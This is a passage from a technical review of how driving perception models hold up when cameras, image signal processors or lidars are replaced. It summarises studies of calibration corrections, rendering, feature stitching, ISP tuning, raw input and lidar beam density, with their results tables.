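- Software re-renders each new camera's image as if a nuScenes camera in the same place had taken it, which corrects the focal length and the field of view.
- For StreamPETR, a second step takes the row pattern found with the empty images and stretches or compresses the part below the horizon by the ratio of the two camera heights. Sparse4D receives an equivalent correction to its height input.
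- The detector's memory keeps the half-second spacing of the training data. StreamPETR runs five copies of the memory, starting a tenth of a second apart, so it still produces detections for every frame.

All the settings for these two detectors come from the calibrations of the old and new rigs. None of the corrections uses labels from the new vehicle or updates the network's weights. Vehicle mAP for StreamPETR rose as follows:

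| Corrections applied | Rig A (one camera) | Rig C (five cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| None, correct calibration only | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Re-rendered images | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| Re-rendered images and row correction | 0.243 | 0.207 |
| All three | 0.475 | 0.420 |

On rig C, more than half of the gain came with the change to the memory, and the row correction contributed only 0.007. The steps came in a fixed order, so each step's share of the gain could differ in another order. The heights differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 m, and a larger difference, like the one Kumar and colleagues tested, would probably make height matter more.

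Rescaling the time stamps doesn't replace the third correction. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a related detector from Autoware, an open-source driving system. Giving the network time stamps half a second apart lowered its vehicle mAP on rig C by 0.011, whereas writing to memory every half second raised it by 0.061.

On rig A, Sparse4D scored 0.392 without corrections, compared with 0.014 for StreamPETR, and corrections raised Sparse4D's score to 0.467. Sparse4D uses the calibration to calculate where each candidate object would appear in the image and reads the features there, so new calibration values have a direct effect. StreamPETR's score of 0.041 on rig C therefore reflects its design as well as the new cameras.

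Re-rendering also discards part of the new picture because the nuScenes cameras have a narrower field of view, and on rig A this lowered Sparse4D's score. For that detector, the researchers left the images unchanged and adjusted only its reference frame.

### What a score of 0.420 leaves unsolved

The ground-truth boxes came from software that detected and tracked objects in lidar data, not from human annotators. An AI agent that handles both images and text then reviewed the tracks. The corrections did not use these labels, so label leakage could not have inflated the results. But if the lidar software and the reviewer both missed a car that the camera model found, that detection would count as false. The absolute scores are less certain than the improvement, since every version of a detector was scored against the same labels.

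The study gives no score for a detector trained on rig C, so it is unclear how far 0.420 is from the best score possible with those cameras. Results on public data suggest a sizeable gap. The corrections raised StreamPETR's mAP from 0.070 to 0.232 when it was moved from nuScenes to the Waymo dataset, but a different type of detector trained directly on Waymo scored 0.552.

Zhu and colleagues also compare their method, Released-to-Real, with CoIn3D by Kuang and colleagues, which retrains the detector. CoIn3D gives the network maps of focal length, distance to the ground and the direction of each pixel's ray, and trains it on extra images rendered from random camera positions. On Waymo, with an older, single-frame relative of StreamPETR, CoIn3D had the higher mAP (0.200 against 0.164), but Released-to-Real scored higher on a combined metric that also counts errors in position, size and heading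 (0.317 against 0.309). The retrained detector found more of the cars and placed them more accurately, while the corrected frozen model estimated their size and heading better.

On rig C, even the best version of the Autoware detector was worse at detecting pedestrians than vehicles, with a mAP of 0.271 compared with 0.481. The pedestrian figure is less reliable, because the test data contained only 293 pedestrian boxes and 9,676 vehicle boxes.

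To test how the remaining errors affect driving, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed was given the detections in 16-second simulated drives. It succeeded in 71.4% of drives with the uncorrected StreamPETR, 79.9% with the corrected one and 89.7% with the true objects. At-fault collisions occurred in 25.8%, 15.2% and 6.9% of drives respectively, so the corrected detector still led to more than twice as many collisions as perfect detection. A second, learned planner did better with the corrected StreamPETR (60.7%) than with the true objects (56.8%), which suggests that the planner limited those results.

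### Converting the training data

Another approach is to convert the old training data to match the new camera's images. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* for a move from an SUV to a subcompact car. They used the CARLA simulator to record every scene with two sets of six cameras at once. The subcompact set sat 50 cm lower, and its cameras were closer together. Lenses, traffic and weather were identical, so any loss in detection accuracy came from the cameras' positions.

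To convert the data, the team trained a neural radiance field for each recorded scene, a network that learns the scene's 3D structure and colours from ordinary pictures and can produce views from new positions. They first recreated the original SUV pictures to check quality, then rendered what the subcompact's cameras would have seen. The old 3D labels remained valid because the cars in the scene had not moved. The team then trained each detector on the rendered pictures and tested it on images from the subcompact set.

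The table shows mAP on a scale from 0 to 100. All scores are for the subcompact's cameras.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

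On average, changing the cameras lowered scores by 18.5 points, and the rendered data recovered 10.7 of those points, or 58%. Nearly all of the recovery came from the first three detectors. BEVDet gained almost nothing, and BEVFormer regained 1.3 of its 10.3 lost points.

BEVFormer without any adaptation (50.8) also beat every other type of detector after adaptation. It starts from fixed positions on a map of the surroundings, uses the calibration to find where each position appears in the images, and reads the features there. It received larger images than PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet, which may account for some of its lead. StreamPETR lost the most, 35.4 points, consistent with its poor initial performance on the Toyota rigs. The detector may matter more than the correction method for a developer who expects to change cameras.

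Some of the remaining loss comes from the rendering, which blurs details and adds artefacts. Detectors trained and tested on rendered subcompact images scored 5.6 points lower on average than those trained and tested on the simulator's own subcompact images. The lower viewpoint also reduces scores, and no conversion can remove this loss because nearby cars hide more of the road. Even detectors trained for their own cameras scored 3.4 points lower on the subcompact than on the SUV.

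The conversion took about 1.5 hours of training per scene, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. It also needs 3D boxes around moving objects, which a labelled dataset already has. The experiment involved no real cameras, and Embacher and colleagues leave real data, bad weather and very wide or very long lenses for future work.

### Reconnecting a frozen driving policy

Some driving systems feed a perception network's internal numbers into a second network, the policy, which chooses how to steer and brake. If engineers replace the cameras and retrain the perception network, the new version will encode the same street differently. A policy trained on the old encoding may then drive badly even if the new perception network is good.

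Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, insert a small translation layer between the two networks. If z₁ is the old encoding of a scene and z₂ the new one, the simplest version of this "stitching" looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that

z₁ ≈ A z₂ + b

The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University calculated A and b from 2,048 pairs of encodings of the same scenes. Their second version was a convolution that mixes 32 channels at each position of the feature map. They trained it for one pass through the data to reproduce a labelled map of the surroundings, keeping both neighbouring networks frozen.

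In the test of a sensor change, the old rig had four cameras with a 120-degree view, and the new one had six, mostly with a 70-degree view, mounted 20 cm lower. Both had a lidar. The perception network for the new rig was trained on nearly 40,000 labelled samples, so only the policy and the model that predicts how the scene will develop stayed frozen. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

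| Method after the sensor change | Driving score (out of 100) | Adaptation time |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15.3 | – |
| Linear stitching | 43.8 | 0.02 hours |
| Convolutional stitching | 91.2 | 0.91 hours |
| Retraining everything after perception | 97.6 | 22.18 hours |

The original system scored 98.6. Li and colleagues conclude that a sensor change needs a more expressive mapping than a linear one. But the convolution also mixes its channels linearly, and only a normalisation step follows it. The convolution's advantage may come as much from its training as from greater expressiveness, because the training optimised for a correct map of the surroundings instead of a close match between encodings.

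Much of the drop to 15.3 comes from replacing the perception network. Retraining the network from a different random start, with the same sensors and data, cut the score without adaptation to 34.9, and linear stitching restored it to 96.0. A developer who retrains the network for new cameras should therefore expect the policy to fail without adaptation, even if the cameras are nearly identical.

All the driving tests took place in CARLA and covered one type of situation, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic from the left, on routes of about 300 m. A score of 91.2 in these tests is little evidence of performance on motorways, around pedestrians or in bad weather. The simulator also makes it easy to record the same scene with two rigs, which the linear version requires. On a real road, an engineer would have to mount both sets of cameras on one vehicle,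 and the two sets could not occupy the same positions.

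## Changing the image signal processor

The ISP can change while the lens, sensor and mounting stay the same. A carmaker may move to a new chip, a supplier may retune the old one, or a software update may alter the processing. For example, iPhones add artificial noise to the blurred background of portrait photos. According to *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025), the iPhone 7 Plus's noise pattern under iOS 11 was unrelated to its pattern under iOS 10.

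### One pixel through the stages

ISPs run their stages in different orders, but Yahiaoui and colleagues note that almost all contain the same basic stages. One example is a pixel on a pedestrian's grey coat, recorded by a hypothetical 12-bit sensor.

The sensor adds a constant, the black level, to every reading so that noise in the dark doesn't push values below zero. The image signal processor (ISP) subtracts it. With a black level of 256 and a maximum reading of 4,095, a reading of 640 becomes (640 − 256) / (4,095 − 256) = 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. This value is linear, so twice the light would give 0.20. If a new ISP subtracts 200 instead, the same reading rises only slightly, to 0.11. But a deep shadow with a reading of 276 goes from 0.005 to 0.020, almost four times as bright.

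Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not record. Suppose a pixel under a red filter has green neighbours of 0.10 to the left, right and above, and 0.30 below, where a bright wall begins. A simple method averages all four and estimates green as 0.15. An edge-aware method averages only along the direction in which the neighbours agree, here horizontally, and estimates 0.10. Methods that use less computation tend to leave staircase patterns on edges and false colours in fine textures.

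White balance compensates for the colour of the light. Under a warm street lamp, the grey coat might read 0.10 in red and green but only 0.05 in blue, so the ISP doubles the blue channel. Some ISPs choose this gain by assuming that the whole scene averages to grey, and others by assuming that the brightest patch is white. A new chip with a different rule might multiply blue by 1.6, leaving the coat slightly yellow. Yahiaoui and colleagues expect lane detection to suffer most from such errors, because yellow and white lines are already hard to tell apart under sodium lamps.

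The colour matrix then corrects for leakage between neighbouring pixels and for overlap between the colour filters. It replaces each channel with a mixture of all three, for instance

new red = 1.3 × red − 0.2 × green − 0.1 × blue

These factors add up to 1, so a grey pixel keeps its value, but strong colours shift. If the noise in the three channels is equal and independent, this row also amplifies it by √(1.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or 1.32. The mixing is usually a smaller correction than white balance. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10 to 20% of the main channel at most, whereas the gains for single channels can differ by a factor of three or more between sensors and light sources.

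Noise reduction averages each pixel with its neighbours. A bilateral filter gives more weight to neighbours of similar brightness, which preserves strong edges but not faint texture. If the weave of the coat alternates between 0.09 and 0.11, a strong filter may return 0.10 everywhere, and no later step can restore the weave. Some newer ISPs use a neural network for this stage. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) replaced one such network with another and fed the output to a frozen model that predicts image quality. The predictions still correlated with the true quality (0.86 to 0.88), but their absolute values became less accurate. Fine-tuning the model on the new denoiser's images improved them.

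The tone curve has the largest effect on the coat. Displays and human eyes respond to light in a non-linear way, so the ISP brightens dark areas, typically with

output = 255 × value^(1/γ)

With γ = 2.2, the coat's linear value of 0.10 becomes 90 on the 0–255 output scale. A chip with γ = 1.8 turns it into 71. The second curve also lowers the output for a linear value of 0.01 from 31 to 20 and for 0.40 from 168 to 153, but leaves black and white unchanged. Adding a constant therefore can't undo the switch, but raising each output (as a fraction of 255) to the power 1.8/2.2 can, apart from rounding errors.

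Many ISPs also apply local tone mapping, which adjusts the contrast of each region separately. The same coat may have a pixel value of 90 beside a lit shop window and 120 in front of a dark hedge. No single formula converts one chip's local tone mapping into another's.

Sharpening exaggerates edges. A common method, unsharp masking, subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original, multiplies the difference by a gain, and adds the result to the original. Suppose the coat, with a pixel value of 90, borders a wall with a value of 130, and blurring changes the two border pixels to 100 and 120. With a gain of 1, the sharpened pixels become 80 and 140, and with a gain of 2, they become 70 and 150. Too much gain creates halos and amplifies noise. In a preliminary experiment, Yahiaoui and colleagues tuned the sharpening settings for a pedestrian detector and improved its accuracy by 14%.

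Finally, JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. A strength of 23 becomes 20 with steps of 10, and 16 with steps of 16. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

### The phone experiment

Cidon and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the chain made the classifier's results differ between their five phones. They define instability as the share of images that the classifier gets right on one phone and wrong on another.

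Two desktop programs, ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, served as stand-ins for phone ISPs because no phone's ISP could be swapped. Both programs converted the same raw photos, taken with the iPhone and the Samsung, into uncompressed pictures. In separate tests, ImageMagick saved the raw photos in different file formats and at different JPEG qualities.

| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
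| Phone (five models) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Software ISP (Photoshop, ImageMagick) | 50.0%, 54.8% | 14.1% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |

The classifier was 4.8 points more accurate on images processed with one software ISP, ImageMagick, than on the same images processed with another, Photoshop. For 14.1% of images, it was right on only one of the two versions. These figures imply that it was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of images and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%. File size was a poor guide to accuracy, since JPEG files at quality 50 were a twelfth the size of those at quality 100 and the classifier scored half a point higher on them.

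The instability figures can't be added together because the effects overlap. Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences between ISPs may explain much of the instability between phones, but their follow-up test weakens this conclusion. They had the iPhone and the Samsung save both a JPEG and a raw file of each picture, then converted all the raw files with ImageMagick, which served as a shared ISP. If the phones' ISPs had caused most of the disagreement, this should have removed most of it, but it reduced instability by only 11.5% on average. The 14.1% figure therefore shows how much the choice of ISP can matter, but doesn't measure how much it contributed to the instability between these phones. The rest could come from lenses, sensors and random noise, or from processing that the phones had already applied to their "raw" files.

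Cidon and colleagues also report that fine-tuning reduced instability by up to about 75%. Their training on paired Samsung and iPhone photos, which they call stability training, minimises

L = L₀(x) + α × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

where x and x′ are the Samsung and iPhone photos of the same object, L₀ is the usual classification error, f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer, and α sets the weight of the penalty for representing the two photos differently.

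The paper doesn't show how the 75% was calculated, but the figure roughly matches the drop from the original 14 to 17% to the 3.9% that remained after this training. If that is the source, the 75% compares an unadapted model on five phones with an adapted one on two. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on Samsung photos, the reduction is 46%.

Paired photos from every new phone are hard to collect. A variant of the method replaced the iPhone photos with software distortions of the Samsung ones, randomly changing hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality. This cut instability from 6.6% to 4.5%. Training on software distortions did not help against real camera changes in the later ImageNet-ES tests, so it does not replace testing on the new device.

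### Nine phones, four years later

Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, repeated the set-up with nine phones from Samsung, LG and Google, each on a tripod in front of a monitor in a dark room. They were studying federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without uploading their photos. They trained a separate model on each phone's pictures and tested it on the other phones' pictures, instead of running one existing classifier on every phone.

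Accuracy fell by 19.4% on average, and by between 1.0% and 50.7% depending on the pair of phones. The smallest losses were between two Google phones, the Pixel 2 and Pixel 5. The Galaxy S22, the newest Samsung, was the hardest phone to move to, with an average loss of 33.6%. The loss also depended on the direction of the move, and was 32.7% from the LG G7 to the Pixel 5 but 20.0% from the Pixel 5 to the G7. These losses are larger than the differences in accuracy between Cidon and colleagues' phones, probably because each model had been trained on pictures from a single phone, whereas the earlier classifier had learned from web photos taken with many cameras.

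Kim and colleagues then trained a model on pictures from one software ISP and changed the ISP's stages one at a time. Leaving out white balance cut accuracy by 56.0%, and leaving out the tone curve cut it by 49.2%. Since no manufacturer would leave out either stage, these figures are better evidence of which stages matter most than of how much a new chip would reduce accuracy.

Based on this result, they chose to multiply the colour channels by random factors and apply a random γ during training. With lab data from all nine phones, this raised the average accuracy from 64.0% to 66.8% and the accuracy on the worst phone from 61.2% to 63.8%. The full method, which applies the distortions only to phones whose data the shared model already fits well, reached 67.4% and 64.7%. On a public dataset of ordinary users' photos from more than a thousand types of device, however, it raised average precision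 only from 47.7 to 47.8.

### Driving detectors under altered settings

In *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, Molloy and colleagues tested how retuning an ISP affects 14 detectors that had been trained on COCO's ordinary processed photos and were not retrained. They took 580 raw photos of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park, with 8,156 labelled objects, and processed them with an open-source software ISP whose default settings an expert had tuned for human viewers. Then they varied one ISP stage at a time and ran the detectors on the results.

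Small changes from the default settings did little harm, and losses grew gradually as the settings moved further away. Averaged over the detectors, changes in contrast did the most damage, followed by sharpening, noise reduction, gamma, hue, saturation, local tone mapping and the demosaicing method. This order depends on the range tested for each stage, and some ranges were extreme. Hue, for example, changed in steps of 60 degrees, enough to turn red into yellow. Among small changes, those to contrast, gamma and saturation did the most harm.

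Distant pedestrians are more at risk than these averages suggest, since detection worsened earlier and more severely for objects smaller than 150 by 150 pixels than for large ones. Most of the added errors were missed objects. Under the strongest noise filter, missed objects lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, by 39.7 points, up from 24.7. For YOLOv5m, a faster design, this loss rose from 17.8 to 21.0 points.

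The average confidence of both detectors rose as the filter blurred the images, probably because they stopped reporting the difficult objects and only the easy ones were left in the average. An engineer monitoring average confidence after an ISP change would have seen an improvement while the detector was missing more pedestrians.

Molloy and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN on photos processed with many ISP settings. This version detected small objects better than one trained on the default settings alone, by more than 5% at the most extreme contrast. Under a strong noise filter, both versions began to fail at the same point, since training can't restore detail that the filter has removed. The team trained both versions on its own small dataset and mentions no held-out images, so part of the gain may come from testing on scenes from the training set.

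*Same Scene, Different Pipeline* (Vijayakumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors retrained for each image pipeline. The researchers processed raw night-time driving images with 21 ISP configurations that varied gain, gamma, saturation, noise filtering and sharpening. They also included the raw images with and without gamma correction, then fine-tuned four detectors on each of the 23 versions of the data, giving 92 models.

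Gamma and gain had negligible effects. Saturation, which sets how far colours are from grey, mattered most. YOLOv8m lost 26.2 mAP points across the range of saturation settings, but Faster R-CNN lost only 2.2. Detection got worse with distance at every setting, up to the study's limit of 75 metres.

The study trained each model on images like those it was tested on, so it measures how much useful information each setting leaves in the image, not how much a frozen model's performance drops when the setting changes. That explains the apparent conflict with Molloy and colleagues over gamma. A gamma curve changes nearly every pixel value, which disturbs a frozen detector, but the change is almost perfectly reversible, so a retrained detector can adapt. The "negligible" result therefore doesn't show that an operator can safely update a chip without retraining the model.

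Lost information can't fully explain the effect of saturation, though. Faster R-CNN had the same images as YOLOv8m and was hardly affected, so most of what a detector needs must still have been there. Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019), in *ISP4ML*, found a similar effect in a simpler test. They raised every pixel value to the tenth power, which makes images very dark but is reversible, and trained and tested a classifier on the result. It scored 3.7 points lower than one trained on ordinary pictures. Some networks learn less well from certain kinds of image even when no information is lost.

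### The case for raw images

A developer could bypass the ISP and feed the network raw images. Raw values are proportional to the light, have a high bit depth, and contain noise that no filter has altered (*ILLRAW* (2026) summarises the argument). They also keep shadow detail and faint texture that an ISP may discard. Bypassing the ISP also helps a product that will outlive its chip supplier, because retuning or replacing the ISP can't shift the model's input.

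*Exploring the Viability of Bypassing the Image Signal Processor* (Cahill, Parsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that bypassing the ISP had a negligible effect on object detectors for driving and saved computation and energy. In the night-time study, single-stage detectors such as YOLOv8m did as well with raw input as with the default ISP's output. *Beyond RGB* (2025) feeds raw images through several ISP functions in parallel and combines the outputs. It reports better detection than with processed images across seven raw datasets.

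Other results favour some processing. *Toward RAW Object Detection* (Xu, 2023) presents 25,000 driving images with a 24-bit dynamic range and reports that detectors designed for ordinary images do much worse on them, and that the drop grows as the range widens. In the *RAWild* experiments, a detector fine-tuned on images from a default ISP beat one fine-tuned on plain raw input on all six test sets, by 1.7 to 11.4 points at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

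Hansen and colleagues found that small classifiers scored an average of 7.0 points higher on processed images than on raw ones, while ResNet-101, a large classifier, scored only 2.3 points higher. Tone mapping, which spreads out the raw values crowded near black, accounted for most of the gain for the small classifiers. Noise reduction added less than 0.3 points. A developer who wants raw images could therefore keep the tone mapping and drop much of the rest.

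The main objection to bypassing the ISP is that raw images depend on the sensor even more than processed ones do. An ISP helps make images from different sensors look alike, and without it a network has to handle each sensor's colour filters, black level and noise itself. Hansen and colleagues trained a classifier on simulated images from one car-camera sensor and tested it on simulated images from another. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points with an ISP tuned for each sensor, and from 53.9% to 31.7% without an ISP.

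Hansen and his co-authors worked mostly at Arm, which sells ISP designs, and simulated their raw images from processed photos. But independent results on real cameras are consistent with theirs. When Kim and colleagues trained on raw data from one phone and tested on another's, the average loss ranged from 31.7% to 56.4% depending on the target phone, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for processed pictures. In *UniISP*, whose learned ISP takes raw photos as input, training on Sony instead of Nikon data lowered mAP on Nikon images by 6.3 points.

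The performance loss depends on how much the sensors differ. For the closely related iPhone XS Max and iPhone X, *RAW-Adapter* (2025) reports that the score of a baseline model that labels every pixel fell only from 57.55 to 54.21. Public raw datasets differ far more than these two phones do. Liu, Chang and colleagues worked with bit depths from 10 to 24, and the accuracy of their raw-input detector dropped sharply whenever colour temperature, exposure or bit depth differed from the training conditions.

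A raw file may already have been processed. *SNIC* (2025) measured the noise of several cameras at increasing sensitivity settings. Noise rose steadily on the Sony cameras, as physics requires, but levelled off in iPhone raw files, although the team had written an app that switched off all optional processing. The researchers conclude that the iPhone smooths its raw data in a way that developers cannot disable. A model that reads these files would still depend on Apple's software.

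Raw input therefore makes sense if the sensor will stay in service for years and the ISP is likely to change. If the sensor is more likely to change, an ISP tuned for each new sensor probably protects a frozen model better. However, *RAWDet-7* (2026) points to a shortage of large, well-labelled raw datasets, so most developers can only train on images that some ISP has already processed.

### Training the ISP for a frozen network

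A third option is to keep the ISP and choose its settings for the model instead of for human viewers. In a 2026 interview with AutoSens, a vehicle-sensing conference organizer, Arm's lead ISP architect Alexis Lluis Gomez says manual tuning for a new sensor can take months. Arm proposes to automate the tuning with a differentiable ISP, a software copy of the chip that calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the model's error. Training then adjusts the settings while the model's weights stay fixed, and engineers load the final settings into the real chip's firmware.

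The method still requires labelled raw images from the new camera. Gomez expects it to need far fewer than retraining the network would, because an ISP has far fewer parameters, but he gives no figures. He concedes that it can only correct differences that image processing can fix. Arm expects the first chips built on the design in 2027.

In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on robots. They used frozen models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into arm movements. They first measured, mostly in simulation, how sensitive these models were to the ISP. Exposure mattered most and bit depth least, with several models working normally on only three bits per colour channel.

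They then trained a small neural ISP in front of each frozen model to make the model's movements match recorded demonstrations. With PI-0.5, the success rate in normal light stayed about the same (96.8% with the fixed ISP, 96.1% with the trained one). It rose from 59.6% to 89.2% in low light and from 21.8% to 66.7% under extreme overexposure. The trained ISP also combined six frames to reduce noise, which may explain part of the gain in low light. These tests changed the lighting but not the camera. A comparable test with two real cameras would have to measure how many labelled images the new camera needs.

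## Replacing a lidar or its firmware

A lidar measures distance directly, so it avoids the focal-length problem that cameras have. Any correctly calibrated lidar will place a car 30 m away at 30 m. Replacing the lidar changes how many points land on the car, what pattern they form and how bright they are. A firmware update can change the same things on the existing sensor.

### From laser pulses to points

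The light of a lidar's pulse travels to the object and back, so

distance = speed of light × time / 2

and an echo after 200 nanoseconds means that the object is 30 m away. A common design stacks 16 to 128 laser beams, each at its own vertical angle, and spins the stack 10 or 20 times a second. In the user manual of Ouster (2021), a US lidar manufacturer, each beam takes 512, 1,024 or 2,048 measurements per turn. For a beam with vertical angle φ that points in the horizontal direction θ, software converts the distance r into a point:

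x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ

The manual's full formula also corrects for the small gap between the laser and the axis of rotation. Ouster's sensors report distance, a brightness value (reflectivity), the number of laser photons that came back, and the infrared light from the surroundings.

Range varies widely between lidar models and also depends on their settings. Clearpath Robotics, a robot maker, lists maximum ranges of 15, 45 and 80 m for three Ouster lidars on dark surfaces that reflect 10% of the light. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 measurements per turn shortens the range of two of those models by about 16%, according to Ouster's manual. Setting the "signal multiplier" to 3 improves range and precision but lowers the maximum distance the sensor can represent from 270 m to 90 m. Echoes from farther away then wrap around, so a lorry at 100 m could appear at 10 m.

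One lidar pulse can produce several echoes, for instance from a raindrop and the wall behind it. Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* describes settings for reporting the strongest return, the last one, or both. Velodyne lists another of its lidars at about 300,000 points a second with single returns and 600,000 with dual returns.

### How many points hit a pedestrian

Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.4° apart and it fires every 0.2° as it turns. A pedestrian 1.8 m tall and 0.6 m wide, standing 40 m away, takes up 2.6° vertically and 0.86° horizontally. About 6.4 beams hit the pedestrian, each about 4.3 times, for a total of 28 points. In general, for an object of height h and width w at distance d,

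points ≈ h × w / (d² × Δφ × Δθ)

where Δφ and Δθ are the vertical and horizontal spacing in radians. A lidar with half as many beams over the same field of view has twice the Δφ, so the number of points halves:

| Distance | Beams 0.4° apart | Beams 0.8° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 111 | 55 |
| 40 m | 28 | 14 |
| 80 m | 7 | 3.5 |

The halving is only approximate because a beam either hits or misses. At 80 m the pedestrian is 1.3° tall, so one or two of the sparser beams hit, giving two to four points, which are hard to tell from a signpost's.

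The number of points a lidar puts on a pedestrian depends on the vertical gap between its beams as well as the number of beams. Velodyne's 64-beam HDL-64E covers 26.9° vertically and its 32-beam HDL-32E covers 40°. If the beams are evenly spaced, the gaps are about 0.43° and 1.3°, so replacing the first with the second leaves about a third of the points on a pedestrian instead of half. Lidars with equal beam counts can differ too. Vision Systems Design's *LIDAR sensor from Velodyne LiDAR provides high resolution in captured 3D images* compares two 16-beam models with gaps of 2.00° and 1.33°. The model with 1.33° gaps puts about 1.5 times as many points on a distant pedestrian but covers a narrower vertical field.

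The number of lidar points per object varies widely between public datasets. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) reports that a pedestrian's box contains an average of 155 points in KITTI, 91 in Waymo, 51 in ONCE (a Chinese dataset recorded with a 40-beam lidar) and 12 in nuScenes. The sensor is only part of the reason. Cars in ONCE have more points than cars in KITTI (424 against 253), although KITTI's lidar has more beams, because cars are closer to the sensor on ONCE's dense city streets.

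CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, scored 60.2 mAP on the ONCE dataset when trained on ONCE and 9.9 when trained on KITTI. Part of that gap comes from the labels, since KITTI only has boxes for objects in front of the car, and part from differences in streets and car sizes. Measuring the effect of the lidar alone requires two lidars that record the same scenes.

### The Bosch study

For *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022), Richter, Faion and colleagues at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, recorded with two lidar models simultaneously. Their car had 64-beam Hesai Pandar64P and 32-beam Velodyne VLP-32C lidars alternating around its roof. It drove 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather. The team used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes.

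They trained one detector on the Hesai data and another on the Velodyne data, with the same design (based on PIXOR, which views the point cloud from above) and the same random starting weights. Then they tested each detector on data from both sensors. The paper gives only relative differences in average precision, so the table puts them on one scale, with the weakest combination of training and test sensor set to 100. The last column shows how many points an object needed, on average, for the detector to find it half the time.

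| Trained on | Tested on | Average precision (weakest = 100) | Points for 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai | Hesai | 125 | 62 |
| Velodyne | Hesai | 117 | 72 |
| Velodyne | Velodyne | 106 | 70 |
| Hesai | Velodyne | 100 | 98 |

Both detectors did better on the Hesai data, including the one trained without any. That detector needed slightly more points per object on the Hesai (72) than on the Velodyne (70), but the Hesai produced enough extra points to more than make up for this. Richter and colleagues conclude that a denser lidar at run time helps regardless of which lidar supplied the training data.

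They also found that on each test sensor, the detector trained on that sensor performed better. Training on the denser data made the detector about 6% worse on the Velodyne.

Replacing the Velodyne with the Hesai raised a frozen model's average precision by 11%, and retraining would have added another 7%. Replacing the Hesai with the Velodyne lowered it by 20%, from 125 to 100. Retraining would have recovered only 6 of those 25 points, so most of the loss came from the Velodyne's sparser data.

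The point counts can be converted roughly into distances. Suppose an object at 60 m returns 62 points to the Hesai and half as many to the Velodyne. The number of points is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so the object would have to be within about 34 m to return the 98 points that the Hesai-trained detector needs with the Velodyne. A detector trained on the Velodyne needs 70 points, which the object would return at about 40 m.

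The lidars were mounted so that two Hesais and one Velodyne could see an object in some areas around the car, and one Hesai and two Velodynes could in others. The benefit of testing on the Hesai was largest where it had the most extra points, while the benefit of matching the training sensor was the same everywhere, which supports the view that the two effects are separate. However, the results come from one detector design and one pair of lidar models, which also differed in field of view and manufacturer. The point counts come from smoothed curves, so a difference as small as 70 against 72 may be noise.

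### Six lidars in the same simulated streets

A simulator can record a scene with more lidars than fit on a car. In *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) simulated the same scenes as six different sensors would record them. They started from real scans from each sensor and divided every point by its distance, which leaves only the direction of the laser pulse. Some pulses return no echo, so they merged several scans to get the complete pattern of directions. They then placed computer models of cars, trucks, pedestrians and two-wheelers into precise scans of real streets and calculated the distance to the nearest surface in each direction.

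Each sensor has 14,000 frames, half for training and half for testing, and the objects and labels are the same across sensors. The team, mostly from Baidu and the University of Macau, trained five detectors on each sensor's data and tested them on the others. The table shows mAP for detectors trained on the simulated 64-beam HDL-64E. For the sparser sensors, it also shows the same detector's mAP when trained on that sensor ("matched").

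| Detector | 64 beams | 40 beams | 32 beams | 32, matched | 16 beams | 16, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 64.2 | 62.8 | 36.3 | 46.1 | 26.4 | 39.7 |
| SECOND | 67.3 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 48.4 | 23.0 | 39.1 |
| PointRCNN | 41.7 | 44.7 | 27.6 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 37.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 72.0 | 70.6 | 39.9 | 53.5 | 27.5 | 46.3 |
| CenterPoint | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 56.9 | 27.7 | 47.6 |

With 16 lidar beams instead of 64, CenterPoint's score dropped by the most points (50) and SECOND's by the largest percentage (66%). PointRCNN's score dropped the least on both measures, by 20 points or 48%, although it was also the lowest to begin with. These results contradict the paper's text, which says PointRCNN was affected most because it works directly on individual lidar points instead of sorting them into a grid first.

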